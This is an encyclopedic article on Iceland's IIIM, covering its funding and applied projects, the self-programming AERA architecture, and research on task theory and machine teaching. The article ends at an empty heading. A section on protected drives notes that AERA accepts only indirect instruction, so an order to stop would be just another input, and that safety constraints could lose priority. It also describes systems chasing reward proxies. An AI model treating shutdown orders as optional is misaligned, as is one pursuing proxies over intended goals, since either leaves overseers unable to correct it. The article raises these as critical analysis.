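# The Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines: research on self-programming AI and the refusal of military funding

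## The founding of the institute in 2009, its method and its work for Icelandic industry

The Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines (IIIM, in Icelandic Vitvélastofnun Íslands) is a small non-profit in Reykjavík that researches artificial intelligence, automation and simulation. The computer scientist Kristinn R. Thórisson founded it in 2009, in close partnership with Reykjavík University. The institute advises Icelandic companies and public bodies and builds prototypes for them. Thórisson's group also has the longer-term aim of building machines that learn by writing and revising their own code. Its main result is the AERA system. In 2015 IIIM adopted a policy of refusing military money and partners who depend on it.

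Thórisson (Þórisson in Icelandic spelling) took his doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1996, with a thesis on computer characters that hold conversations, and joined Reykjavík University in 2004. A year later he co-founded its AI laboratory, the Center for Analysis and Design of Intelligent Agents (CADIA). He also worked with Honda on software that let the humanoid robot ASIMO play board games with children. He became convinced, largely through assembling big systems like these by hand, that hand-building would never produce a general intelligence.

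### From laboratory to institute

The case for a second organisation alongside CADIA was that academia and industry work on different timescales. Thórisson told Allan (2015), for the magazine profile *Master and Servant*, that academics think ten years ahead, while a company needs working results within two or three years. IIIM was to work in this gap, which he called a "chasm", on problems three to nine years from use. According to *Three programs given STPC grants*, an announcement from the Icelandic Centre for Research (Rannís), companies would bring practical questions and universities would supply doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and faculty. Companies' needs would drive about 60% of the projects and the institute's own interests the other 40%.

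Þórisson's (2018) slides for a Reykjavík audience, *Íslenskar vitvélar*, show the division of labour as a loop in which CADIA does academic AI research, IIIM does industrial AI research, and ideas and people circulate between them. IIIM would take no more than one partner from any industry at a time, to avoid competing with its partners or setting them against each other.

In practice the two bodies are closely linked. Thórisson (2015), *Is It Ethical to Create Intelligent Machines?*, an issue of the institute's newsletter, gave its address as the second floor of a Reykjavík University building in Nauthólsvík. IIIM is legally separate, however, and the "ses" after its Icelandic name marks it as a self-owning foundation, which has no shareholders. IIIM's *A Bridge between Academia and Industry* names three founding members: CADIA, the university's School of Computer Science, and CCP, the Reykjavík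 company behind the online game EVE Online. Dealroom's *Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines*, a company database entry, puts the staff at 2 to 10 people, which probably leaves out the students and university researchers who do part of the work.

### The grant and what came after it

The plan behind IIIM's funding predates the 2008 financial crisis, but the money dates from Iceland's recovery, and IIIM presents its founding as part of that recovery. Iceland's Science and Technology Policy Council settled the research areas in December 2007, and the call for ideas went out the following April. According to Matís, a food-research company that took part in five of the bids, 82 ideas came in, and in June Rannís invited ten groups to submit full applications in October, which became the month Iceland's three large banks collapsed. The three winning programmes were IIIM, a geothermal energy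 cluster, and a centre for research on gender, equality and diversity, later known as EDDA.

The grant ran for seven years. Iceland Review (2015) reported that IIIM had received ISK 400 million (then about USD 3.1 million) from Rannís, roughly half of what similar initiatives abroad get. That averages ISK 57 million a year, which looks high compared with the ISK 35 million a year that its sister centre, EDDA, received for its last four years, after an external review in late 2012. Either IIIM had a larger share or the 400 million includes other money from Rannís. Rannís' *Robust Continuous Machine Learning of Complex Realtime Communication* records a separate competitive grant to IIIM of ISK 19.1 million for 2011–2013.

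Since 2015 the institute has relied on contracts, competitive grants and corporate research money, some of it from the network-equipment company Cisco. Thórisson's model was DFKI, the German research centre for AI. In his 2018 slides he argued that DFKI had started in a position like IIIM's, and that over thirty years it had reduced the share of its income from state and municipal grants from 100% to 7% while growing to 900 researchers in five cities. IIIM has become less dependent on one public grant, but if Dealroom's figure is roughly right, it has not grown as DFKI did.

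At a congress in May 2018, Thórisson presented the institute's results so far, which IIIM (2018) listed as over 50 scientific articles, more than 60 news items and interviews, numerous industry projects and several awards. These are measures of activity and are little guide to the economic return on Iceland's money.

In April 2024, the Canadian consultancy Small Globe delivered an impact analysis of the whole Centres of Excellence programme to Rannís, written by H. Thorsteinsdóttir. IIIM summarises the analysis in *Iceland's AI readiness*, where it describes itself as self-sustaining and says it contributed to the post-crisis recovery. The only figure it gives is that nearly half of its research collaborations involve international partners. Because the summary mixes the evaluator's findings with IIIM's self-description, phrases like "world-renowned" are best read as the institute's view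 of itself, not as evidence of Small Globe's view.

### Hikers, knees and startups

The applied project with the clearest result is a system for finding lost hikers. The idea came from Óskar Valtýsson, head of telecommunications at the national power company, and the Icelandic firm Rögg turned it into a product. A rescue helicopter carries a small mobile-phone base station. When a missing person's phone connects to it, the equipment calculates the distance from the time a signal takes to reach the phone and return. Repeated measurements narrow down the position. The phone only needs to be switched on. IIIM designed and prototyped algorithms for the system. Rögg's founder, Baldvin Hansson, says in a testimonial for the institute that his company could put them "straight into the software".

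The Icelandic Coast Guard tested the equipment 15 times, and on 11 September 2013 a helicopter crew used it to find a hiker near the Svínafellsjökull glacier, at night, in rain, with visibility on the ground of about five metres. Haverdee (2013), who reported the rescue for a helicopter news site, wrote that the device can locate a person to within a square of 60 by 60 metres. He did not mention IIIM, so the only sources for its contribution are IIIM itself and Rögg. IIIM lists GPS signals among the data its algorithms used, but in Urgent Communications' *Iceland-based Rögg works with Range Networks to develop search-and-rescue technology*, a manager at Range Networks, which supplied the radio hardware and software platform, insisted that the product needs no GPS at all. Perhaps the prototype and the finished system differed.

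IIIM's work for Össur, the Icelandic maker of artificial limbs, did not go beyond a study. In 2014 Garrett and Thórisson wrote a technical report on using machine learning to help artificial knees adapt to environmental conditions. In its testimonial, Össur credits IIIM's analyses with showing the company "unexplored ways" to reach its goals, but it mentions no product.

IIIM and Reykjavík University began work on the youth substance use tool with a proof-of-concept grant from the European Research Council. Thorisson wrote in *All posts by Kristinn Thorisson* that the team would build a layered computer simulation of teenage substance abuse. Towns and governments could use it to ask what-if questions and judge prevention programmes, and counsellors could train with it. IIIM counts the tool among its achievements. It also had two smaller commissions. One was software for the mobile devices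 of police officers on patrol, which was under development in 2015. The other was a year-long study for Iceland's association of state-authorised auditors on how auditors regard AI and where they might use it.

IIIM and CADIA opened the High-Tech Highway (Hátæknihraðbraut) for new companies at their AI festival in October 2014. A startup brings a technical problem, and researchers from both institutions help it evaluate ideas, build and test prototypes, or write grant proposals. Emil Harðarson of Mesher, a startup with a phone app for buying clothes online, said IIIM turned his company's practical problems into research questions that students could take on as final projects. The 2009 grant was meant to pay for this kind of link between university and industry.

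### Constructionist and constructivist AI

The research on self-programming machines, which none of these jobs required, comes from Thórisson's other goal, artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is AI that can learn and perform a wide range of tasks its designers did not prepare it for. In *From Constructionist to Constructivist A.I*, the paper of his 2009 keynote, Thórisson (2009) defined a generally intelligent system as one that can study and learn disparate tasks, facts and situations in surroundings about as complex as the real world. A machine that could learn to repair cars, wash dishes and cook dinner would qualify, as would one that could learn to negotiate peace treaties.

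Thórisson calls the usual way of making AI *constructionist*. People design the parts, write the code for each and decide how they connect. In his alternative, *constructivist* AI, people write only a small starting program, the seed, and the system grows its own knowledge and structure from there. The term "constructivist" alludes to Jean Piaget, the psychologist who held that children construct their own knowledge. Conscious Entities (2010), a blog on the philosophy of mind, called the term an unfortunate choice because several other fields already have their own constructivism.

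His argument starts from what hand-building had achieved in his own laboratory. Examples included ASIMO and an artificial radio host that learned, while talking to people, to avoid interruptions and awkward pauses. His group's systems had reached more than 80 modules, most of them a few pages of code. He and his colleagues had spent a decade on a method for extending such systems without constant rewriting. The method partly worked, but he judged the gain over standard methods to be linear at best, while faults from modules interacting in rare and complicated ways grew exponentially with the size of the system.

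He argued that a mind needs attention, learning and analogy, which he calls transversal functions, meaning that they touch nearly every part of the system. Attention, for instance, has to control how the whole system uses its computing power, including which of its own thoughts it examines. An engineer cannot add that as module 81, because the other 80 are closed boxes with fixed inputs and outputs. And since the architecture cannot rewire itself, it cannot learn as a whole. He also did not expect separate laboratories to solve the pieces and join them later, because a mind has many different parts with dense connections between them, and cutting it up destroys the connections. He compared this to studying an ecosystem by looking at one lake and three animal species.

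He concluded that general intelligence needs more complexity than manual software development can produce, even with improved methods, so the system must generate its own code and organise itself. He acknowledged that this is an "operating assumption". The weak point seems to be the estimate of size. The AI of 2009 was much worse than animals at learning and robustness, and he inferred from this that systems must become exponentially larger, but the gap could have other causes. He also conceded in a footnote that critics might find two systems a narrow base for such a general claim.

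The keynote's alternative is more a research agenda than a design, and Conscious Entities noted the lack of a detailed recipe. Two of its proposals matter most for what followed. The first is that a system acting in the real world must sense how fast events move, estimate how long its own thinking will take, and relate the two, or it cannot plan to meet a deadline. The second is to build the system from hundreds of thousands of very small, transparent components, each no bigger than a short function, because a program can only revise components it can understand, and large ones take too much intelligence to understand. Thórisson called this "peewee" granularity. He knew of one system built that way, which ran on software by his collaborator Eric Nivel and performed in live theatre in Paris in 2005. He could not say whether the components had to be so small.

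Thórisson (2012) restated the case in a book chapter, *A New Constructivist AI*. He argued that no existing architecture combined system-wide attention, analogy-making and learning, and that designers should stop building mental functions directly and work on the principles from which an architecture can grow.

An obvious objection is that trained neural networks reach a complexity far beyond manual coding without Thórisson's methods. Engineers write a fairly short program that fixes a network's layout and training procedure, and training then sets the numerical weights, of which there may be billions.

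He came closest to answering this in an interview, *Kristinn Thórisson on constructivist AI* (Muehlhauser, 2014). He said that every approach then available was constructionist, including the "sub-symbolic" ones, a term that covers neural networks. He did not defend the point at length, but his reasons can be inferred from the interview and his university page. The page defines a constructionist system as one whose programmer decides the domain, even if the system improves by itself within it. In the interview, he said that designers of learning systems still had to pick the tasks, define the inputs and outputs, and arrange the training for each new task. On this view, a neural network is constructionist because people design its task and architecture by hand, whether or not they set its weights.

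That was a fair reply to the networks of 2014, most of which did one job, but it is much less convincing against large language models, whose developers do not list the tasks in advance. Helgi Páll Helgason, who wrote his doctorate on attention mechanisms under Thórisson, acknowledged this in an essay for IIIM in the days of GPT-4, writing that a model asked for a proof of Pythagoras' theorem as a German poem will usually manage it. He objected that neural networks approximate functions by interpolating between training examples, with no guarantee that the result is correct. But no system that learns from experience comes with such a guarantee, and Thórisson says that learners misunderstand things. For him the test is whether the learner can find the faulty piece of its knowledge and repair it without starting again.

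*The Future of AI Research* (Thórisson and Minsky, 2022) calls for a single system that represents causes and effects, builds up its knowledge step by step on its own, and reasons from experience. Training has largely resolved the older concern that nobody could ever write enough code by hand. The newer demand concerns how a machine stores and corrects what it knows while it is running, the problem AERA was designed to solve.

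## AERA and the HUMANOBS experiments, 2009–2014

Thórisson and Eric Nivel developed AERA in HUMANOBS, an EU research project on machines that learn social skills by watching people. The project ran from January 2009 to June 2012 and cost €3.11 million, of which the EU paid €2.025 million, according to *HUMANOBS*, a copy of the EU's open data on the project. Reykjavík University coordinated the work. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists as partners the University of Palermo, the Polytechnic University of Madrid, Italy's National Research Council in Rome, the Swiss university SUPSI (whose AI laboratory is IDSIA) and the Edinburgh company Communicative Machines, but not IIIM. *Welcome to AERA*, on OpenAERA's website, dates IIIM's funding of AERA from 2012, so the institute shares credit for the system with the university and partners in four other countries.

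The applicants promised the EU a virtual television host that could interview people through speech and gesture and run a ten-minute programme. By the end of the project, its social skills would match those of an average human host. It would learn these skills by observation, because programming them by hand could take decades.

### Ikon Flux and Replicode

Ikon Flux, the software behind the 2005 theatre performances in Paris, was a forerunner of the project. Its development began in 1998. Nivel and Thórisson described it in *Self-Programming* (2009) as a system of short programs that all ran in parallel and could rewrite one another. The theatre system, Loki, had about 300,000 such objects and controlled the stage machinery for a total of 20 days, adjusting to the actors and to changes in the script. Nivel and Thórisson took this as evidence that the approach worked in real time, but time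 and money pressures had prevented any formal evaluation.

For AERA they created a new programming language, Replicode, which Nivel and Thórisson specified in the 101-page *Replicode* (2013). A Replicode program waits for data that match its pattern and then produces new data or new programs. The language has no loops and no "and" or "or" operators. According to OpenAERA's *Replicode*, it is this simple because the system has to understand the code it writes, which is much the same reason Thórisson gives for small components.

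### Facts, models and goals

*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, a 2013 technical report by Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, described the whole design of AERA. The name stood for Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture. "Autocatalytic" means that its parts produce further parts, "endogenous" that its behaviour comes from its own goals and operation, and "reflective" that it can examine its own workings. The group now also uses the name Autonomous Empirical Reasoning Architecture.

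The simplest piece of knowledge in AERA is a fact. It contains an observation, a likelihood between 0 and 1, and the time interval, in microseconds, during which the system treats the observation as true. A counter-fact records that something did not happen. Predictions and goals have the same form but concern expected or desired states. Several facts can form a composite state. For example, something yellow with a line number and a licence plate is a bus.

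Each model links a left-hand pattern, the cause, to a right-hand pattern, the effect. The patterns use variables in place of particular values, and equations called guards calculate the values on one side from those on the other. A guard might give an object's next position as its present position plus its speed multiplied by the time elapsed. All guards in the 2013 version were linear, so the system had to approximate more complicated relationships by applying linear ones repeatedly.

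AERA uses each model for both prediction and planning. When an observation matches the model's left-hand pattern, the system predicts an instance of the right-hand pattern (forward chaining). When a goal matches the right-hand pattern, the system adopts an instance of the left-hand pattern as a sub-goal (backward chaining). Suppose a model encodes the rule that a cube moves with the hand that grips it. If the system detects the hand moving, it predicts where the cube will go. If its goal is to move the cube, it adopts moving the hand as a sub-goal. Sub-goals produce further sub-goals until one is a command that a device can execute. While time allows, the system simulates the results first and drops any sub-goal that would defeat a more valuable goal.

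The chain of goals starts from the drives, which the designers write into the seed. A drive such as "keep operating successfully" does not correspond to anything a sensor could detect, so the designers also write a few top-level models that tie each drive to something observable, such as a reward from the system's owner.

### Learning from surprise

AERA learns when a prediction fails or when a goal comes about without the system having predicted it. A small program then looks through recent inputs for an explanation. It sets aside inputs that existing models already account for and builds candidate models from the rest, with the earlier event as the cause and the surprise as the effect. Nivel and colleagues admit that treating whatever came first as the cause is closer to guessing than to proving. The system tries the guesses out and scores each one:

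reliability = correct predictions ÷ (all tested predictions + 1)

The extra 1 lowers the scores of models with little experience. A model with one correct prediction out of one scores 0.5, while a model with 99 out of 99 scores 0.99. If a model's score falls below a threshold, the system stops acting on its predictions but keeps checking them, so the score can recover. If the score falls below a second, lower threshold, the system deletes the model. A long record makes the score slow to change, so the system also calculates a temporary score from a fixed number of cases to account for changes in the environment.

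Nivel and colleagues illustrate the process with a system that wants to reach Reykjavík University by bus. The system starts with a model in which any bus goes there, whatever its colour, line number or licence plate. Two yellow buses on line 19, with plates SX445 and KH203, go to the university, but a yellow 14 and a yellow 15 do not.

The system stores the first success as an exact case: yellow, 19, SX445. The second success differs only in the plate, so the system replaces the plate with a variable and gets a general condition for success, "yellow, line 19, any plate". With two successes out of two, this condition has a reliability of 2/(2+1) = 2/3. The failures differ from each other in both line number and plate, so they yield a general condition for failure, "yellow, any line, any plate". With four cases now on record, this condition scores 2/(4+1) = 2/5. The line 19 condition drops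 to the same score, although no line 19 bus has gone anywhere else. The denominator seems to count every trial of the original model, so the score partly measures how much of that model's history a condition explains.

The condition for failure is too broad because it also covers line 19, so the system adds another model to block it there. Eventually the system stops looking for a particular plate and reaches the university anyway, which it had not predicted. It then builds a model that mentions only colour and line number. This model does the work of four and needs less computing time.

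### Deciding what to think about

A running AERA system has many more possible inferences than it has time for. It treats each pairing of an input with a model as a job and ranks the jobs by value. The likelihood of a prediction is the product of the reliabilities of all the models in the chain that led to it. The rest follows from three formulas, in which U is a positive constant:

urgency = 1 − time left ÷ (longest time left for any input + U)

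expected value = urgency × likelihood

priority = expected value of the input × utility of the model

For a job that makes a prediction, the model's utility is the highest expected value among the unachieved goals it has produced, relative to the best model in the system. Suppose the most distant deadline is 9 seconds away, U is 1 second, and a prediction due in 2 seconds came through two models with reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.8. Its urgency is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8, its likelihood is 0.72 and its expected value is about 0.58. A model with a utility of 0.5 would process it at a priority of about 0.29. For jobs that produce sub-goals, the utility depends on the model's predictions instead, and a goal loses value if the desired state is likely to come about anyway. (The urgency formula seems to contain a slip: it gives an expired goal the maximum urgency of 1, where the accompanying text has zero.)

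AERA constantly recalculates the priorities of its jobs and drops those that wait too long. It attends to whatever is at the front of the queue, and has no separate module for attention, planning or learning. This design answers Thórisson's objection that nobody can add attention to a finished system as one more module.

### The two dialogue experiments

By the time of the tests, the television programme had become an interview at a table of objects. Two people talked over a simulated video call in which each saw the other as an animated figure. Sensors tracked their head and arm movements, and software recognised their words and followed their intonation. An AERA-based system, S1, received these data live. It then replaced one of them and had to be able to play either the interviewer or the interviewee.

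In the first experiment, the interviewer told the interviewee to pick up cubes and spheres and put them somewhere else. S1's seed contained four commands (move hand, grab, release and point at), categories for what it perceived, such as colour and speech, and models of what the commands do. It also had a few top-level goals, including pleasing the interviewer, which the designers defined as getting the interviewer to say "thank you" or ask a new question.

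S1 watched for about 2.5 minutes, or 17 turns of conversation, and afterwards made no errors in either role. It had learned to grab an object before moving it, to connect "there" with a pointing gesture and to work out what "it" referred to. It had also learned that it could get an object moved by asking the other person.

The second experiment used a can, two kinds of bottle, a cardboard box, a newspaper and a wooden cube, and the interviewer asked about their materials and how to recycle them. The designers limited the vocabulary to 100 words because the speech recogniser made too many mistakes with a larger one. They gave S1 no grammar or list of sentences. They added models to the seed to reward the interviewer for getting the interviewee to speak, and the interviewee for speaking. S1 watched for about 20 hours, or 8,000 turns. Again Nivel and colleagues found no errors afterwards, whether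 in word order, choice of answers or timing of gestures.

The researchers also analysed the recordings for t-patterns, which are sequences of events that recur at similar intervals more often than chance would explain. Experienced coders marked the events. The most frequent pattern was a question followed by an answer, both when two people talked and when S1 took either role. In the second experiment, a single pattern of 49 events occurred in all three conditions and covered 77% of their combined time. The human conversations had somewhat more complex patterns, and S1 took turns slightly more slowly.

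This is good evidence that S1 had learned the timing of an interview, but much weaker evidence that its answers were correct, because a wrong answer at the right moment would produce the same pattern. Nivel and colleagues judged correctness by inspecting the videos. Their recordings of S1 in the second experiment lasted tens of minutes for each role. The interviews S1 had watched ran at nearly seven turns a minute, or about 200 turns in half an hour. Even if S1 made no errors in 200 turns, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

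S1 watched two of the system's developers, and in the second experiment it was tested on one of them. Nivel and colleagues reported no test with strangers, but they argued that its skills should carry over to other people because the developers were not actors and did not follow a script.

One episode does suggest that S1 had learned more than a routine. It had seen an interviewer interrupt near the end of an interview because time was running out. When S1 was the interviewer, the human deliberately answered the first questions at excessive length, which S1 had never seen happen. S1 predicted that the interview would overrun, and interrupted. This is only one anecdote, but it is what we would expect if S1 had connected interrupting with the deadline.

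The second experiment took about 480 times as much observation as the first. Nivel and colleagues attributed this to the number of possible sentences and said it was too early to tell whether the method scales. They also acknowledged that a system which learns only from surprise has difficulty with hidden causes, and that AERA lacked curiosity, in that it could not form a hypothesis and test it by experiment. They had tried to start learning through random movement, but left this out of S1 because it depended on goals that the designers injected by hand.

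Nobody outside the group appears to have reproduced either experiment, but other researchers have taken an interest in the ideas. *ActPC-Chem* (2024) proposes an AI system made of rules that rewrite rules, compares it with AERA, and calls some of AERA's specific commitments unnecessary. *Dalek* (2026) cites AERA as a system that grows from a seed by adding and deleting parts.

### Bounded recursive self-improvement

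Nivel and colleagues call AERA's learning recursive because the models it learns help it learn better ones. Better models produce better goals and predictions, which the system uses to direct its computing time to more useful work. The executive, the program that schedules jobs and contains the procedure for building models, stays fixed, so AERA rewrites its knowledge and skills but not its basic method of learning. AERA can also model its own operation and adjust it, for instance by raising its thresholds when computing power is short. The group had built this function, but S1 did not use it, so the experiments did not test the most self-referential part of the design.

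Jürgen Schmidhuber of IDSIA, a co-author of the technical report, had earlier proposed a more radical design in *Gödel Machines*. The machine may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for rewrites, once it has proved that the change is useful. The proof starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial code and a utility function, which measures success.

No one had built such a machine by 2013, and Nivel and colleagues explained why they had not tried. Finding a suitable rewrite would take either extraordinary foresight from the programmer or a search that would probably need too much computation. The machine would then have to prove that making the rewrite was better than continuing to search, and that all later rewrites would remain beneficial. In the Ikon Flux paper, Nivel and Thórisson had already argued that complete axioms for modern hardware and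 operating systems were unattainable.

AERA tests changes to itself by experience instead of proving in advance that they are safe. Each change adds or removes one very small part. A new model starts with a low reliability, so it has little influence until it has predicted well, and the system removes models that predict badly. Nivel and colleagues concluded that AERA therefore needs no protection against destructive rewrites. That is plausible for any single change, but the system can detect a bad model only after it has failed, and they intended AERA for machinery such as cars and power grids, where one failure can do serious damage. They also admitted that the rewrites would be useless in a deceptive or adversarial environment.

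Others have since made the same trade-off. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) drops the proof as impractical and tests rewritten coding agents by experiment, while the process that selects agents for rewriting stays fixed. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a feasible Gödel machine remained elusive until powerful agents based on language models arrived. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes several similar systems. OpenAERA still calls AERA the only implemented system for bounded recursive self-improvement, which is now hard to defend unless "bounded" has a very narrow meaning.

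### Protected drives and outside control

Limited time, memory and knowledge restrict AERA's self-improvement, as they would any machine's, and its designers impose further limits. They do not let the system rewrite how it manages its motivations, since it might then free itself from their constraints. Ikon Flux could not rewrite its internal drives either.

In the same passage, however, Nivel and colleagues say that no external operator can control such a system directly. It can take only indirect instruction, which it must evaluate in light of what it knows, "like a human would". OpenAERA's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that only the system itself can modify the processes by which it maintains and reorganises itself.

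Fixed drives and indirect instruction have opposite effects on safety. Fixed drives have the advantage of preventing the system from giving itself new purposes, but they don't help if the designers chose the wrong drive or tied the right one to the wrong observable. S1 was supposed to please the interviewer, but it pursued a "thank you" or another question. The difference hardly matters in a friendly interview. It might matter in a system with more options, and then someone would need to correct the drive from outside. If the system really takes only indirect instruction, it would treat an order to stop as just another input. Engineers could presumably still cut the power or edit the memory, but Nivel and colleagues do not discuss how an operator would intervene.

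The drives may also be less fully protected than they appear. A drive can be a constraint, and Nivel and colleagues suggest, among other measures, lowering the priority of some drives when a system is overloaded. A safety constraint could then remain in memory unchanged but have less influence on what the system does. Designers could presumably exempt such drives.

### The code in 2026

AERA's code is open source, on IIIM's GitHub account. In its user notes as of May 2026, OpenAERA warned that only the examples for version 1.2 of Replicode really work, because the syntax has changed. On a checklist of functions the developers have demonstrated, learning from the failed prediction of a fact is ticked. Learning from a goal achieved unexpectedly, the other trigger in the 2013 design, is ticked only for goals that something should not be the case. The entry for resolving contradictory predictions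 is blank. An outsider probably could not repeat the interviews just by downloading the code, though this does not cast doubt on what S1 did in the experiments. OpenAERA describes Replicode as the work of a very small team, neither fully implemented nor fully explored, and offers no manuals or support.

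## Research on tasks, teaching and understanding, 2014–2026

The S1 interviews showed that AERA could learn one complicated skill from a small seed. They could not show that it was a general learner, because the group tested S1 on nothing else and there were almost no good tests of generality. Thórisson and Bieger (2015) complained that most evaluation methods give a single score, which offers little insight into the system and can't be meaningfully compared with its score on another task. Few people had proposed ways to measure how well a system learns, what it carries over between tasks or how its skills decay. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint in *AI GAMESTORE*, writing that conventional benchmarks typically assess narrow abilities, and propose testing AI on games made for people.

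### A theory of tasks

In *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory* (2016), Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues argued that AI researchers choose tasks case by case and cannot say how a board game relates to answering questions. An aeronautical engineer, by contrast, can raise the wind speed in a simulation and know what the change means for the aircraft. Thórisson and colleagues argued that a standard set of tests would soon be out of date and would favor specialized systems. They wanted to place all tasks on common physical scales, so that researchers could compare two systems even if each had done a different task.

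In their outline, a world consists of variables, the values each may take, a starting state, the rules by which states change, and any relations that always hold. A problem is a starting state with goal states to reach and failure states to avoid. It becomes a task when someone assigns it to an agent. How it is assigned affects what the task is, so giving a full description in advance makes a different task from giving a reward after each good move. The task includes the agent's body, because the body determines what the agent can sense and change, but it doesn't include the agent's mind. Every task has a time limit and an energy budget.

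Their example is a car on a frictionless surface. It starts at position 2 with 10 joules of energy and must pass position 10 within 5 seconds with some energy left. The agent observes only the car's position and controls only its power, from 0 to 10 joules per second. At full power, the energy runs out after 1 second and the car coasts to the target, arriving after 2.863 seconds. At 0.15 joules per second, it arrives after 9.865 seconds with 8.52 joules left. Neither run meets the stated goal, since the first uses up the energy and the second misses the deadline.

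The same physics shows which runs would succeed. If the agent picks one power setting and keeps it, and the energy lasts, then

arrival time = (12 ÷ √power)^(2/3)

Settings between about 1.15 and 2.64, or 15% of the range, satisfy both limits. An agent that chose its setting at random would succeed about 15% of the time, and would succeed on two drives in a row about 2% of the time. Thórisson and colleagues propose using such a figure, the share of possible action sequences that solve a task, to calculate in advance how easily the task can go wrong.

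This measure is limited because it assumes a performer that acts at random. A maze with an arrow painted at every turn is as hard for such a performer as an unmarked one, but much easier for anything that can learn what arrows mean. Counting every sequence is also feasible only for very small tasks, and even washing the dishes involves many variables. Thórisson and colleagues acknowledged that the theory did not yet exist and that researchers would have to build it piece by piece.

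### Balancing a pole with the controls reversed

The software came before the theory. *FraMoTEC* (Thorarensen, Thórisson and colleagues, 2016) presented a framework for assembling test tasks from modules, and in 2020 the group introduced SAGE, the Simulator for Autonomy and Generality Evaluation. *Comparison of Machine Learners on an ABA Experiment Format of the Cart-Pole* (Eberding, Thórisson and colleagues, 2021) used SAGE to test how five learners respond when a familiar task changes.

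In the cart-pole task, a pole is hinged to a cart, and the learner keeps it upright by pushing the cart left or right, fifty times a second, with a force of 10 newtons. An attempt ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart travels more than 2.4 metres from the centre. A learner passes when it averages 195 steps, or 3.9 seconds, over 100 attempts in a row. In the main condition, the experimenters swapped the controls after the learner passed, so that the command for left pushed the cart right. After it passed again, they switched the controls back. The physics did not change, so a learner that knew how its pushes affected the pole would only have had to exchange the two commands.

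Four of the learners used reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour in response to rewards. The fifth was a version of NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System of Pei Wang at Temple University in Philadelphia. All five did far worse as soon as the controls changed. In a separate test, Eberding and colleagues gave one of the reinforcement learners, the actor-critic, 250 attempts with normal controls, then between 250 and 1,000 with reversed controls, then 250 with normal controls again. The longer it had practised with reversed controls, the worse it did when the normal ones returned, because it had to unlearn one skill to acquire the other.

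It is less clear which learner coped best. According to the abstract, only NARS performed comparably before the first swap and after the second. According to the discussion, two reinforcement learners, the Q-learner and the double deep Q-network, passed faster after every swap, which Eberding and colleagues attribute to their constant exploration. The learners also worked under different conditions. The Q-learner and NARS cannot handle continuous measurements, so the experimenters sorted these into bands, giving 2,592 possible situations for the Q-learner and 256 for NARS. NARS also had a third option, not pushing at all. As Eberding and colleagues concede for the Q-learner, such bands give a learner some of the designers' knowledge. I trust any ranking of the learners much less than the finding that the reversal hurt all of them.

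AERA was not among the five. Eberding and colleagues expected it to cope because it treats the sudden failure of a model with a long record of success as a sign that the situation has changed. It then sets the model aside and reloads it when the old situation returns. Eberding and colleagues planned to test AERA on a changing task in the next phase of the research.

### Artificial pedagogy

In *Raising AI*, Bieger, Thórisson and Garrett (2014) thought that AI developers often expect machines to learn without being taught, like children left in a library to work out how to read. They distinguished a system's potential intelligence, the most it could reach in its lifetime, from the intelligence it has realised so far. Good teaching closes the gap faster and may also allow designers to reach a given level with a less capable system.

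Bieger and colleagues described nine methods of teaching a learning system. A tutor can add rewards along the way, split a task into parts, begin with easy versions, or pick the situations the learner finds hardest. The tutor can also take over the learner's controls, demonstrate, call out instructions, explain in advance, or share the work. The researchers tried the first seven on a simple Q-learner that had to cross a 15-by-15 grid, solve a six-square sliding puzzle, or do both in sequence with the grid reduced to 5 by 5. Each method reduced the training needed for perfect behaviour on at least one task. They plotted only the positive results and described the work as an illustration, not an experimental study.

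The researchers left out explanation. They could have written nearly correct values into the learner's memory before it started, but that would have skipped the hard part, which is working out how an explanation applies to what the learner sees and can do.

Teaching can also go wrong. If a tutor rewards a chess pupil for capturing pieces, the pupil may pass up a certain win to capture more. Human tutors are also slow compared with a simulated learner, which can take thousands of steps a second, so lessons that reduce the number of steps may still lengthen the training.

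*The Pedagogical Pentagon* (Bieger, Thórisson and Steunebrink, 2017) named the subject "Artificial Pedagogy", a science of teaching to run in parallel with the science of learning. Language models have since made explanation much easier to study. *AI Pedagogy* (Patania, Annese and colleagues, 2025) found that language models learned new material better from a mixture of explanations and their own questions than from direct access to the information. Dimitri Ognibene, one of its co-authors, had worked on AERA. Patania and colleagues criticise conventional training as "Piagetian" because it leaves the learner to discover everything alone, a criticism that is awkward for constructivist AI, which takes its name from Piaget's constructivism.

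### Four tests of understanding

A teacher needs to know whether a pupil has understood or only learned to give the right answers. *About Understanding* (Thórisson, Kremelberg and colleagues, 2016) defines an agent's understanding of a phenomenon by the models it has of it. Understanding increases as the models include more of the phenomenon's relevant parts and relations and represent them more accurately. An agent may therefore know the inside of a thing well but not how it relates to its surroundings. The agent shows its understanding through its ability to predict the phenomenon, achieve goals with it, explain it, and create or re-create it.

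An agent that has noticed that the water in an electric kettle boils a few minutes after a red light comes on can predict boiling. It may not know that the light has no effect on the water, so if it has to boil some, it might try shining a red lamp on it. To achieve the goal reliably, it needs to know that pressing the switch leads to hot water, but not what happens in between. An agent that can explain the kettle knows that current heats an element and the element heats the water, so it can work out why a kettle with a broken element lights up but stays cold. An agent that can re-create the phenomenon could design a working kettle, or at least a model with every necessary part.

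Thórisson and colleagues want evaluators to use all four tests because any one alone can mislead. An agent can predict correctly by coincidence or reach a goal through a trick it does not understand.

They then applied the tests to S1, whose phenomenon was the television-style interview. They judged that S1 clearly passed the first two and "partially" demonstrated the other two. They also counted its mistakes more exactly than the 2013 report, which had found none, and reported four minor grammatical errors in 73 utterances, or about 5%.

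The case for explanation is weak. It rests on AERA's models being readable and directly representing causes and effects, so that anyone who inspects them can see why S1 acted as it did, but S1 itself explained nothing. S1 could say that making new paper causes 75% more air pollution than recycling, but the experiment did not test whether it knew anything about pollution. If S1 understood anything, it was how such a sentence fits into an interview.

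The group has continued to work on explanation. Thórisson's *Selected Publications & Presentations* lists a 2021 paper with the hypothesis that a general learner must generate explanations for itself to learn without a teacher. A 2024 paper by Eberding, Thompson and Thórisson on planning by argument won a best-paper award from the AGI Society.

### Cumulative learning and Ethosight

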